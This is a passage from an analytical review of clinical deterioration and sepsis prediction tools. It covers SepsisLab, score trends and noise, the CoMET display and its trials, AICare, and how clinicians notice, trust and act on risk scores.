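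The designers tested the method on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. They hid all laboratory results to imitate a patient who has just arrived, and the model's area under the curve was 0.79. Adding the 9.6% of results that the algorithm selected raised it to 0.89, close to the 0.90 with every result included. Three other types of model improved by 0.06 to 0.08. These are large gains for a small number of tests, but they only measure how well the model sorts past patients, and the test did not change anyone's treatment.

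### Where entropy misfires

SepsisLab decides whether to ask for more tests at all by a different measure from the one that ranks them. It calculates the entropy of the risk *p*:

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

If the entropy of the predicted risk exceeds a preset limit, the system recommends further tests. Entropy is zero when the risk is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%, where it equals 1 if calculated with base-2 logarithms.

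Entropy depends only on the risk, not on whether any data are missing. A patient with complete data and a well-supported risk of 50% has an entropy of 1, the highest possible, so the system would recommend more tests even though none are left to do. Tests can't remove the uncertainty about this patient's outcome.

The opposite error is more dangerous. The man with no lactate result has a risk of 12% and an entropy of about 0.53. If the limit were 0.6, the system would not prompt staff to test his lactate, although the result could double his score and determine whether they should call the rapid response team. If someone ordered the test anyway and the result was raised, his risk would become 24% and his entropy would rise to about 0.80. The measured uncertainty would then be above the limit, so the system would prompt staff for more data only after it had received the one result it lacked.

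The standard deviation doesn't have this fault, since it is zero for the patient with complete data and 6.9 points for the man. It would make a better trigger, but it does not identify the tests that matter to a decision. A test equally likely to put a patient's risk at 60% or 90% would reduce the standard deviation by 15 points, more than twice as much as the man's lactate test would. If the threshold for acting is 10%, that test would not change the decision. The man's test has a higher value of information and should come first by that measure.

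### What the six clinicians thought, and what followed

The same six clinicians then tried the prototype in sessions of about 30 minutes. They thought aloud while exploring the records of ten past patients, five of whom had developed sepsis. All six liked the test recommendations and said they would use them. The nurse thought they would make a more realistic flag than the existing alert. A physician compared them to a reminder to repeat a white cell count when a patient had no laboratory work that day, which is close to how clinicians already think about missing data.

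Some clinicians also questioned whether such a complex model would be reliable, and one warned against showing too much information at once. Two wanted the system to predict the effects of treatments as well as tests.

These responses show that the idea makes sense to clinicians who order tests. They are weak evidence that it would improve care, because the designers had built the prototype around the same six people's complaints, and the sessions did not measure diagnoses, orders or time. The prototype may also lead to more testing. One physician said, "I will order those labs. It's not a problem", but every extra test takes staff time and blood, and some will return false alarms.

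Later in 2024, Yin, Chen and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier algorithm, published a new version in *SepsisLab*. It defines uncertainty as the variance of the predicted risk and separates the part due to missing values from the part due to the model, so it avoids the problem with entropy. It also replaces repeated sampling with a quicker approximation. For example, if each extra unit of lactate adds 4 points to the risk, and the plausible lactate values have a standard deviation of 2 units, the missing test contributes a standard deviation of about 8 points. The approximation works only where the risk changes nearly linearly, so the team trained the model to be nearly linear within the plausible range.

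In three hospital datasets, missing values were the main source of measured uncertainty for the first 15 hours after admission and contributed much less after that. This supports treating a new arrival differently from a patient on the third day. The choice of tests also mattered. In the data from Ohio State University's hospital, adding 8% of the missing values raised the area under the curve to 0.929 when an algorithm chose which values to add, and to 0.811 when they were chosen at random.

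When the algorithm in this experiment chose a test that nobody had run at that hour, the researchers filled in the result with an estimate from the patient's other measurements, which added no new information about the patient. The real results came from tests that clinicians had seen a reason to order. The experiment therefore can't show how much a hospital would gain from the system's purpose, which is ordering tests that doctors would otherwise have skipped. Yin and colleagues described a version inside Epic's software at Ohio State and were still recruiting clinicians to evaluate it.

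Wide use of such a system would also change what a missing test means. A lactate order now suggests that a clinician is worried. If software prompts many of these orders, they will become a weaker sign of worry, and models trained on older records will give them too much weight.

### Telling users what is missing

In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that the output show relevant unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, so that clinicians could review the basis for a recommendation themselves. This was part of the agency's test for software that it does not regulate as a medical device. The guidance treated software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, so the recommendation was not written for most of the systems described here. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026.

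A list of missing inputs would improve most current displays, but "lactate missing" could describe a patient who seemed well or one who has just arrived. The hospital's computer systems often hold enough information to be more specific, with labels such as "oxygen probe off since 2:10", "lactate sent 20 minutes ago" or "lactate not ordered". "Lactate not ordered" is still ambiguous, because the doctor may have decided against the test or never thought of it, and only the people on the ward can find out which.

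## How clinicians follow a score over time

The 71-year-old woman with pneumonia scored 4% at 1 p.m., 5% at 2 p.m. and 9% at 3 p.m. Clinicians who see all three scores, rather than the 9% alone, can compare her with her earlier self as well as with other patients. This helps because people differ in what is normal for them. A rate of 22 breaths a minute may be ordinary for a man with chronic lung disease but a warning sign in a woman who took 14 that morning. Staff can also use the speed of the rise to estimate roughly how long they have. If her score kept rising by 4 points an hour, it would pass 20% by 6 p.m. After treatment, the next few scores offer a clue to whether it is working.

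A trend in a patient's risk score adds information only if the score doesn't already account for it, as when the model uses only the latest readings. Other models also use changes over time, such as the change in breathing rate since the morning. If a nurse using one of these models raises her estimate of the patient's risk because the score is rising, she counts the same evidence twice.

### How much accuracy trends add

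In the largest study, from 2016, Churpek and colleagues analysed 269,999 ward admissions at five hospitals in Illinois. In 6.1% of them, the patient died on the ward, had a cardiac arrest there or went to intensive care. *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* (Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues, 2019) describes how Churpek's team took the current value of each vital sign, which nurses recorded about every four hours, and added one summary of its earlier values. The table shows the area under the curve for two of the six summaries the team tried.

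| Vital sign | Current value only | With slope of previous six values | With change from previous value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Blood oxygen | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Temperature | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The slope raised the area under the curve by an average of 0.013 across all the vital signs, and the change from the previous value lowered it by an average of 0.002. The best combination was the current breathing rate with the highest earlier rate, which had an area of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the current rate alone. These gains are small, and a score that already combines dozens of inputs might gain even less.

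Brekke and colleagues screened 7,366 references and found only one other study that met their criteria. It covered 44,531 Canadian medical admissions. The average points for breathing rate rose from 0.92 in the first five days to 1.46 in the last five among patients who died, and fell from 0.24 to 0.10 among survivors. With more than 2,000 deaths, these averages are precise enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The review calls the changes statistically insignificant because the standard deviations were large, but a standard deviation measures how much patients differ, not how precise an average is. The bigger problem is that a nurse cannot know which five days will be a patient's last, so the comparison does not test a prediction anyone could have made at the time.

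Studies of whole scores also often leave unclear whether a change in score predicts outcomes better than the latest score alone. In one Irish hospital, 10% of patients whose score had risen by the day after admission died in hospital, compared with 1.1% of the others. Patients whose score has risen also tend to have a high current score, which might have predicted these deaths equally well on its own. This problem may also apply to *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality*, which studied 11,331 ward patients at three centres. Su, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Improved inpatient deterioration detection in general wards by using time-series vital signs*, report better detection when a model uses a series of readings.

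### Rises that are only noise

Suppose a patient's true risk stays at 12% all day, but each hourly score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The errors might come from a miscounted breathing rate or a badly placed blood pressure cuff. The difference between two scores contains both errors, so its variance is 3² + 3² = 18 and its standard deviation is about 4.2 points.

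A 5-point rise is then only 1.2 standard deviations above zero, and about 12% of readings will be at least 5 points higher than the one before. Twenty-four hourly readings allow 23 such comparisons, so this patient will appear to get suddenly worse about three times a day. On a ward with 30 such patients, staff would see about 80 false rises a day.

Estimating a trend from more readings reduces the noise. A straight line fitted to six hourly scores has a slope with a standard deviation of 3/√17.5, or 0.7 points an hour, where 17.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the six times from their average. If the patient's risk is climbing by 2 points an hour, the fitted slope is nearly three times its noise, while the change between two consecutive readings is less than half of its noise. This probably helps explain why Churpek's team gained accuracy by using the slope and lost a little by using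 the latest change.

A slope fitted to several scores responds slowly to a sudden change. If the latest score jumps by 10 points after five steady hourly scores, the fitted slope is only 1.4 points an hour. An alarm based on slope alone can also miss a risk that is high but steady. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* includes an alarm that measures slopes over several hours and ignores the current value. A similar alarm for risk scores would not go off for a patient whose risk had settled at 40% the day before.

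### A reliable trend inside a wide band

Errors that two readings share have the opposite effect, because they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If each score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the change is

√(2σ²(1 − ρ))

With σ = 5 points and ρ = 0.9, this comes to 2.2 points. With independent errors (ρ = 0), it is 7.1 points.

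Suppose a patient's risk score rises from 12% to 18%, and the 95% band around each score extends about 10 points either way. The bands run from 2% to 22% and from 8% to 28%, and they overlap so much that a clinician might conclude nothing has changed. That caution is reasonable if the errors in the two scores are independent, because a 6-point rise is then less than one standard deviation of the change. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the same rise is 2.7 standard deviations and very probably real.

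Much model uncertainty is shared in this way. A model that learned from too few patients like this one will probably misestimate her risk by a similar amount at two o'clock and at three. Developers can check this by scoring the patient at both times with every model in an ensemble. Suppose the five models that scored a patient at 8%, 10%, 12%, 14% and 16% give 13%, 15%, 17%, 19% and 21% an hour later. Their scores still span 8 percentage points, but each has risen by 5. A display could show a range for the change as well as for the score.

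Shared errors do not always cancel. If a model's scores are double every patient's true risk, a real rise from 6% to 9% appears as a rise from 12% to 18%, which is in the right direction but twice as large.

New data can also change the score when the patient's condition hasn't changed. The score of the man with no lactate result jumps from 12% to 24% when a raised result arrives. The new score is the better estimate, but he may have been just as ill all afternoon, so the steepness of the rise doesn't show how quickly his condition changed.

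Harrigan and colleagues interviewed five critical care clinicians, who would reassess a patient after any rise in the score, however uncertain the score was. Trusting a trend more than the score itself makes sense when two successive scores use the same inputs and share most of their error. If the error is mostly random, reassessing after every rise means nurses check on stable patients several times a day.

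### The CoMET display

CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories) is a commercial display that shows current risk and recent change together. Each patient appears as a comet on a graph. The head's horizontal position shows the risk of cardiovascular instability, its vertical position shows the risk of respiratory instability, and the tail traces the previous three hours. A short tail on a comet far from the low-risk corner means the patient's risk is high but steady, while a long tail pointing back to that corner means the patient has got worse quickly.

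Spaeder, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, describe the software's use in a 24-bed children's intensive care unit at the University of Virginia. It recalculates both risks every 15 minutes from monitor waveforms, vital signs, blood tests and age. Large screens at the main workstations show every child in the unit and list them in order of combined risk. Staff can also open a graph of one child's scores over the past one to three days.

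A CoMET score is a multiple of the unit's average risk over the next 12 hours, so a score of 1 is average. A score of 4 means a 12% risk where the average is 3%, but a 2% risk where the average is 0.5%. Staff therefore need to know the average to compare a score with a decision threshold. Spaeder and colleagues don't describe any band or other mark to show uncertainty.

In the children's unit, a physician or advanced practice provider must assess any child whose score has risen by 2 within three hours or is above 4. One or both scores were above 4 4.7% of the time, or about 21 times a day.

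Ward nurses may need help reading a display like this. In *Nurses’ experiences with continuous vital sign monitoring on the general surgical ward*, twelve nurses who had worked with wearable monitors said that following trends in vital signs was new on a ward. They preferred to learn it in daily practice, with coaching at the bedside.

### The PM-IMPACCT trial

A randomised trial tested CoMET on adults in an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery unit at the same university. In *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) planned to divide the unit's 56 rooms into 14 clusters and randomly choose, every two months, which clusters would have the display. They expected 10,424 admissions over 20 months, starting in January 2021.

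In the rooms with CoMET, the guideline called for nurses to assess any patient whose score rose by 2 or more within three hours, and to consider alerting the nurse practitioner or resident physician. The guideline did not require any treatment. Keim-Malpass and colleagues chose this cutoff partly to limit alert fatigue. In earlier data, scores rose this much two or three times per ward per day, which is about one alert per nurse every three shifts.

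The evidence for running the trial came largely from newborns. In an earlier multicentre trial of more than 3,000 babies with very low birth weight, displaying a risk score based on heart rate patterns reduced deaths by 20%. The main threat to those babies was sepsis. Adults on a heart ward vary much more in age and other illnesses and can deteriorate in many ways, so they might not benefit as the babies did.

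The results came out in February 2026, in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*. The trial randomised patients by room, so the same staff could care for patients with and without the display, and what they learned from one group could benefit the other. That would make the display look less effective than it is. Research coordinators also joined ward rounds to explain the trends for patients with the display, so the trial tested CoMET together with regular coaching.

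The main outcome was the number of hours without deterioration in the first 21 days, up to 504. A patient who went home without an event counted as 504, and one who died counted as 0. An emergency transfer to intensive care ended the count, so a patient transferred in the second hour would count as 1 even after a full recovery, almost the same as a death. If the display led staff to transfer patients sooner and this saved lives, the earlier transfers would still count against it. This is a realistic possibility, because in the CONCERN trial unanticipated transfers became more common while deaths became rarer.

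A separate paper, apparently on the same trial, tested how accurate the predictions were. According to AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition*, a news item for nurse leaders, the tool accurately predicted deterioration in more than 10,400 patient visits during the COVID-19 pandemic, especially when the cause was respiratory. Its developers had built it five years before the pandemic, so the result is an encouraging sign that the model stays accurate over time, though it does not show that displaying the predictions helped anyone.

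### Cardiac arrests before and after CoMET

Spaeder and colleagues compared the 18 months before CoMET with 18 months after it in the children's intensive care unit, leaving out three months in between.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient days | 8,658 | 10,409 |
| Cardiac arrests | 26 | 25 |
| Arrests per 1,000 patient days | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Arrests per 1,000 patient days in which the heart did not restart | 1.4 | 0.4 |

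The fall in the overall rate could have been due to chance. The fall in arrests where the child's heart did not restart was statistically significant but based on very few cases. The rates work out to about 12 such arrests before CoMET and 4 after.

The clearest improvement was in what happened once an arrest had begun, although an early warning display should mainly prevent arrests. Among arrests linked to inserting a breathing tube, the share in which the heart restarted rose from 50% to 88%. Spaeder and colleagues suggest that staff were more vigilant and better prepared, particularly when inserting a tube into a high-risk child. This is plausible, but better resuscitation training or a different mix of patients could have had the same effect. The study had no comparison unit, did not adjust for age, illness or type of arrest, and lacked records of whether staff followed the response rule.

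The improvement also did not clearly extend to survival. Of the children who had an arrest, 42.5% died in the unit, with no difference between the two periods.

Units can also try to prevent arrests without a predictive model. Spaeder and colleagues cite a programme in which resuscitations fell by 52% after staff introduced twice-daily safety meetings and bedside warning signs. That programme takes much more staff time than a screen on the wall, and we would need a trial comparing the two directly to learn whether the screen adds anything to it.

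### AICare and the value of confidence

The AICare system plots a patient's risk over a much longer period. Zhu, Sui and colleagues designed it after clinicians rejected single risk scores for lacking the "narrative context" of a disease (*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, 2026). For patients on long-term dialysis, each visit adds a point showing the risk of death within a year, and for women pregnant with more than one baby, each check-up adds a point showing the risk of preterm birth. A user can hover over any point to see the risk and the main test results, or lay the history of one test over the risk line. The screen also shows a ranked list of risk factors, a comparison with other patients and a summary written by a language model.

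Zhu and colleagues tested AICare with 16 participants at three hospital sites in China: 11 doctors, two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Thirteen worked in nephrology and three in obstetrics. Each judged ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same records. About half started with AICare and the rest with the summary. The model had got some of the cases wrong.

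| Measure | Static summary | AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Seconds per case (12 participants) | 113 | 118 | 0.77 |
| Correct judgements (8 participants) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.62 |

Lower workload for the same accuracy is a modest benefit. Higher confidence is harder to judge. It helps hesitant clinicians who are right, but does harm if it stops clinicians who are wrong from asking a colleague or ordering a test.

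The accuracy figures come from only 40 judgements in each condition, of which 29 were correct with AICare and 25 without. The paper also seems inconsistent about the number of deaths among the ten cases used for this comparison. It reports five, but the model's reported accuracy on those cases fits only three.

The results by experience are even less certain, though they show why confidence needs to be checked against accuracy. Among the seven junior participants, average confidence rose from 3.0 to 3.7. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy for three of them, whose correct judgements fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. The five senior participants' correct judgements rose from 14 to 20 out of 25. Neither change in accuracy was statistically significant, and a few different answers would remove the contrast between the groups.

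Senior clinicians also examined the display more closely. In screen recordings of nine seniors and three juniors, the seniors hovered over the risk line an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current results 1.7 times, compared with 0.4. Zhu and colleagues call this "adversarial verification". The recordings show that seniors looked at more of the evidence, but a person may hover over a line because they doubt it or because they are still learning how it works. The paper does not report how often each group rejected the model's wrong predictions, which would be a more direct test.

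Participants rated the risk line the most useful part of AICare, at 83 out of 100, although the other parts scored between 77 and 81. A nurse called the trend "far more valuable than a single score". Several participants found the chart messy or overwhelming when they overlaid multiple test results. The study compared the whole system with a static record, so it can't show whether the risk line, the list of risk factors or the written summary reduced the workload.

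AICare also fills in some missing values by carrying the last result forward. Dialysis patients' visits may be weeks apart, so a steady stretch on the chart could reflect a long period without new results. One obstetrician was sceptical about how the system handled missing values.

### When treatment changes the line

A falling score after treatment may mean that the patient is recovering, or only that the treatment has improved the measurements. Supplemental oxygen raises a patient's blood oxygen level even while the lungs are getting worse. If the model includes the blood oxygen level but not how much oxygen the patient is receiving, the score can fall as the patient comes to need more oxygen. A clinician who sees only the falling score might check on the patient less often.

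In *Predictive analytics characterize cardiovascular function and outcomes following cardiac surgery*, Miller, Kausch and Spaeder (2025) studied 296 heart operations on children. They compared CoMET scores with a measure of how much drug support each child's heart and circulation received in the first 48 hours after surgery. The cardiovascular score accounted for about 3% of the variation in drug support, and the respiratory score for about 8%. A child whose blood pressure is normal only because of high drug doses could therefore have much the same score as a child who needs few drugs.

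Successful treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose 100 patients each have a 24% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and treatment prevents two-thirds of deteriorations. If staff treat all 100, 8 will deteriorate instead of 24. A physician who remembers the other 92 may think the score was wrong about all of them, when 16 stayed stable because of the treatment. The remaining 76 would have stayed stable anyway, so it would also be wrong to credit the alert with saving all 92. Nobody can tell from a stable patient's record whether the treatment made the difference.

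Developers can make the same mistake. These patients had a predicted risk of 24% and an observed rate of 8%, so the model seems to overestimate risk threefold. If developers retrain it on these records without accounting for the treatment, similar patients will score 8%. That is below the earlier 10% threshold for calling the rapid response team, so staff may stop treating these patients, and the deterioration rate would return to 24%. Records from rooms where staff could not see the scores, such as the usual-care rooms in PM-IMPACCT, give a better estimate of what happens without an alert.

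This problem makes CoMET hard to judge in the children's unit. Miller and colleagues found that the respiratory score only modestly distinguished the 12 hours before a cardiac arrest from other periods, with an area under the curve of 0.66. The display most needs to work for children with heart disease, who accounted for 80% of the arrests in Spaeder's study. The model may be weak for them. But staff could see the scores, and if they prevented some arrests by responding to the highest ones, the remaining arrests would make the model look worse than it is. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for such responses.

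Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration*, propose avoiding this paradox by predicting when staff will need to act, rather than predicting an event that staff may prevent. They followed 1,529 continuously monitored patients on two Dutch wards and counted unplanned actions such as changes in medication and calls to specialists. Patients with more than 15 such actions were 42 times as likely to die, need emergency surgery or go to intensive care as patients with none.

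Counting staff actions as outcomes captures patients who got worse and were rescued in time. But what staff decide to do may differ from what the patient needed. If a rising score leads a nurse to call a doctor, and that call counts as the event the score was meant to predict, the score will look accurate even if the patient was never in danger.

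## What a score leads clinicians to do

The 71-year-old woman's score reaches 9% at three o'clock, but it can't help her until somebody notices it. That person has to compare it with how she looks and work out why it rose. They may take another set of vital signs or send blood for testing, call a colleague, and eventually start treatment. The later steps generally have greater downsides if she turns out to be well, and different kinds of uncertainty matter at different steps.

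| Step | Cost if the patient is well | Uncertainty that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the score | Seconds | Very little |
| Compare it with the patient | A few minutes | Whether the bedside shows something the record lacks |
| Look for the cause | A few minutes | Whether the rise comes from new results, old ones or the staff's own orders |
| Monitor more closely or order a test | Staff time, some blood | Whether a result could move the risk across a decision threshold |
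| Call a colleague | An interruption to other patients' care | Whether the average risk is high enough |
| Treat or transfer | Side effects, a bed in intensive care | Whether the average is right, and whether treatment would help |

Under the threshold rule, a nurse who doubts the score can still reasonably spend five minutes checking on the woman. Treatment is justified only if her risk is higher, because antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and extra fluid can overload a weak heart.

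### Noticing the score and checking it

Clinicians don't always use a score they can see. Researchers gave 12 clinicians simulated sepsis cases in a mock health record that included laboratory results, physicians' notes and an early warning score. The clinicians did not mention the score in their initial analysis. After interviewers asked about it, they discussed it in later cases but were unsure how to interpret or apply it. The researchers called their approach "trust but verify", and the clinicians based their proposed actions on the clinical data. They may have seen the score at the start and set it aside. Even so, adding an uncertainty interval would probably have made little difference because they weren't using the score.

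*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes a trade-off in how scores are displayed. Pop-ups can prompt immediate action but cause alert fatigue. A score on a dashboard is easier to overlook, though it doesn't interrupt anyone.

Clinicians who notice a score tend to compare it with their own impression of the patient. Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant who had worked with the CONCERN icon for one to six months. The clinicians judged the icon's accuracy mainly by whether its colour matched their own view. They trusted it less when it didn't match and more when it did, although some who treated it as one piece of information among many did not mind an occasional mismatch. Johnson, Cottingham and colleagues, in *From Algorithm to Action*, found that 25 hospital physicians using a mortality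 score also trusted it more when it agreed with their own assessment.

Judging a score this way penalises the most useful warnings, because an early warning about a patient who still looks well will seem wrong when it arrives. A score that always agrees with the physician adds nothing to the physician's own judgement. It is fairer to judge the score by what happens to the patient afterwards. Emergency physicians at Duke University Hospital asked for this kind of feedback on their sepsis system, especially on cases that they had missed and the system had detected. They would also need to see its false alarms, or the feedback would make the system look better than it is.

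Comparing the score with the patient is still worthwhile, because staff see things the record leaves out. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* describes a model that used only the messages hospital staff sent to one another's pagers. It predicted deterioration less well than the Epic Deterioration Index, but combining the two worked better than either alone.

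Clinicians can settle a disagreement with a score by looking for its cause. One physician in the CONCERN interviews investigated a yellow icon and concluded that the patient needed frequent documentation for reasons unrelated to deterioration. Many of the clinicians wanted to know which single value had changed the colour, but when a model combines many inputs, there often isn't one.

The age of the data is easier to display. In *Be Really Careful about That*, Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025) showed prototype displays of deterioration scores to seven physicians and eight nurses. One physician liked the idea of greying out laboratory results more than about a day old. The critical care clinicians who mistrusted a fading risk line had taken the fading for an equipment fault, so fading may work for a single old result but not for the score itself.

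### Acting on a score without trusting it

Duke's Sepsis Watch system shows most clearly that clinicians can act on a score they distrust. Every hour, it estimates whether each emergency patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours, and sorts patients onto coloured cards. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitors the cards, reviews the charts of patients who are at high risk or already meet the criteria for sepsis, and phones the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse helps ensure that the standard tests and treatments are ordered and completed.

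Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven physicians and eight nurses, starting four months after the launch of a machine-learning model. The physicians had limited trust in the model. They complained of missed cases and false alarms, and one had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call about an hour later. Yet physicians also reported watching patients more closely or ordering tests sooner after outputs they didn't trust.

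These physicians were behaving consistently, since another look takes so little effort. The study relied on their own accounts, though, not on records of how often they ordered tests sooner.

In a 2015 study, Guidi and colleagues surveyed clinicians about an older sepsis alert and found a similar gap between opinion and action. After an alert, 44% of physicians and other prescribers and 56% of nurses reported a change in the patient's management, such as closer monitoring, but only 33% of prescribers and 40% of nurses found the alert helpful.

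Many studies define trust so broadly that they obscure the difference between believing a score and acting on it. The framework that Schwartz and colleagues used defines trust as both confidence in a system's advice and willingness to act on it. A physician who doubts a score but orders a lactate test because of it meets only half of that definition. A questionnaire could avoid the problem by asking separately whether the clinician believed the score and what they did next.

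### Trusting a score that offers nothing to do

A clinician can also believe a score and still have no use for it. One physician who saw the prototypes in Butler and colleagues' study gave the example of a score driven 95% by the patient's age: "I'm not going to change her age." The physician could treat low blood pressure if that were driving the score instead. Another participant asked whether a high score meant going to see every patient or just being more vigilant, and added that they were already vigilant.

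Clinicians may delay a procedure even when they find a model's prediction about it credible. Researchers interviewed ten physicians, three nurses, two respiratory therapists and a machine-learning specialist, mostly from one children's hospital in Toronto. The interviewers described a four-month-old on a ventilator who had trisomy 18, a serious genetic condition, and had recently had heart surgery. A simulated model gave a 60% chance that the infant would manage without the breathing tube for 48 hours. Participants generally regarded the prediction as legitimate, but nearly all decided to leave the tube in because they could do more to prepare the infant first.

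The 60% is the chance of success now, not tomorrow. If a day of preparation raised it to 75%, failures would fall from 40 to 25 in every 100 such infants, but the infants would spend another day on the ventilator. A narrower range around the 60% would not help staff compare trying now with waiting a day. The participants also said they would interpret the same 60% differently for a child whose care plan ruled out putting the tube back, since a failed attempt could then be fatal.

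The researchers used the interviews to build a framework for good decisions, in which clinicians consider medical knowledge, the patient's circumstances and the family's goals, as well as the model, its development and what its inputs leave out. Participants most consistently wanted to know how the model had performed on patients in their own unit. When the researchers showed them two contradictory explanations, some became suspicious of the model, while others assumed it had detected something they had missed. That assumption can lead to over-reliance, and more experienced clinicians were not clearly less prone to it.

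The action available in response to a mortality score is often a conversation with the patient. The physicians in Johnson and colleagues' study used the scores to plan ahead and to discuss what patients wanted from their care. Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues report in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* that clinicians saw earlier conversations of this kind as a clear benefit of a tool that predicts six-month mortality in advanced cancer. Such a conversation can distress a family, and it is hard to take back if the estimate was wrong. Johnson's participants preferred reassessing the risk over time to relying on one score, which is sensible when the patient's condition may still change.

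Some clinicians want instructions along with the score. One physician interviewed about CONCERN asked for an "if/then tool" that would pair each score with an action. This physician already followed a routine whenever a patient's icon was not green, opening the chart, looking for a change such as a faster heart rate, then visiting the patient and asking the nurses whether they were worried. For *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction*, Lam, Barras and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, pharmacists and health-data specialists in Australia. Their participants wanted standard responses to a score and the ability to override it.

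Standard responses suit low-risk steps. A rule to repeat vital signs within half an hour will rarely hurt anyone, but a rule to start antibiotics would mean giving them to many patients who don't need them.

Offering an action also does not ensure that clinicians take it. At Penn State's teaching hospital, a rule-based sepsis alert could open a second tool with suggested tests, antibiotics and fluids ready to order. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) found that only 9 of the 80 trainee doctors who knew the alert had ever used the second tool. Some did not know the second tool existed, and many thought the alert usually flagged the wrong patients.

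### What happened after 830 alerts

Most of this evidence comes from what clinicians say. *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) examined what they did at a Korean university hospital. DeepCARS estimates the risk of cardiac arrest and texts the responsible physician and the nurses' station when a ward patient's score reaches 91. In one year, 830 patients reached that score without an earlier decision to limit life support. For 489 of them, physicians called in specialists, moved the patient to intensive care, or formally decided to forgo life support. The other 341 (41%) were only observed.

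The same alert could therefore precede opposite decisions. One patient went to intensive care, while another, perhaps frailer, agreed with the medical team not to go. Medical patients were more likely than surgical patients to have a decision against life support rather than a transfer. Even with a more precise range for the score, the physician could not have determined from it which decision was right, because that depended on whether the patient could recover and what the patient wanted.

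Patients with scores of 94 or more had about 3.5 times the odds of an active response. This doesn't show that physicians were responding to the score, because they could also see the fast breathing and racing pulse that had helped raise it, and might have acted just as often without an alert. The study had no comparison group, and it took place after a mass resignation of trainee doctors had cut the hospital's working beds from 1,178 to 880. The "observation" category may also include some real responses, since a physician who examined the patient and changed a drug would apparently have counted as observing.

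### Nurses and physicians

Nurses often find alerts more useful than physicians do. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract, reports surveys that staff completed within six hours of a machine-learning sepsis alert. The system raised 247 alerts over six weeks. Nurses completed 132 surveys, and physicians and other prescribers completed 83.

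| Response to the alert | Nurses | Prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected sepsis at the time | 38% | 67% |
| Found something new in the patient's condition | 20% | 10% |
| Said the alert changed management | 28% | 6% |
| Found the alert helpful | 40% | 13% |

Two-thirds of the prescribers already suspected sepsis (first row), so the alert often repeated what they thought, which may explain much of the rest of the table. Nurses can also start closer monitoring themselves in response to an alert, while a prescriber may count only a new drug or test as a change in management. At 48 hours, 33% of prescribers found the alert helpful, but only 30 of them answered that survey, and those with a good experience may have been more willing to reply.

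The professions differed much less in the CONCERN interviews, where Schwartz and colleagues found that nurses and prescribers had largely the same reasons for trusting or doubting the icon. But only nurses worried about whether they were charting "correctly" for it. One had tried adding entries to make the score reflect a concern about a patient. If many nurses did this, the link between charting and deterioration that the model had learned would no longer hold. The interviews may make the icon look more popular than it was, because participants knew the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team.

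At Duke, nurses used Sepsis Watch on a screen while physicians were with the patients. The nurses liked the tool and thought it was accurate, but one explained that they did not argue if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis. Nurses also hesitated to call about patients who had just arrived and had little in their records. They often waited for more results, although the model had performed well in the first hour of a visit.

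Here, uncertainty delayed the nurse's call to the physician more than it delayed any treatment. A nurse who calls too early interrupts a busy physician with little to report, but waiting uses up some of the warning time the system was meant to provide. A display could help the nurse decide whether a twenty-minute wait is worthwhile by showing which results are due and when.

### Thirty patients or one

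Clinicians in several of these studies thought scores were most useful for deciding whom to see first. The 12 who worked through the simulated sepsis cases favoured putting the score in a list of patients, and Butler and colleagues' participants also valued the score most for prioritising patients. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* notes that nurses using CHARTwatch, a Canadian deterioration system, used its risk information to monitor patients and assign them to staff.

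A model can rank patients correctly even when its risk estimates are wrong. If it doubles every patient's risk, for example, the order doesn't change. When a nurse has time to see the top five patients on a ward of thirty, small errors in the order of those five matter little because she will see them all. Uncertainty matters more for the fifth and sixth patients, since only one of them gets a visit. But a ranking always puts someone at the top, even when nobody needs help.

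Trends influence the order too. One physician in Butler's study said they would probably ignore a high score that was falling and look at the patients who were getting worse. This could be a mistake, because a patient whose risk has fallen from 40% to 30% is still in far more danger than one whose risk has risen from 4% to 9%, unless staff have already dealt with the cause.

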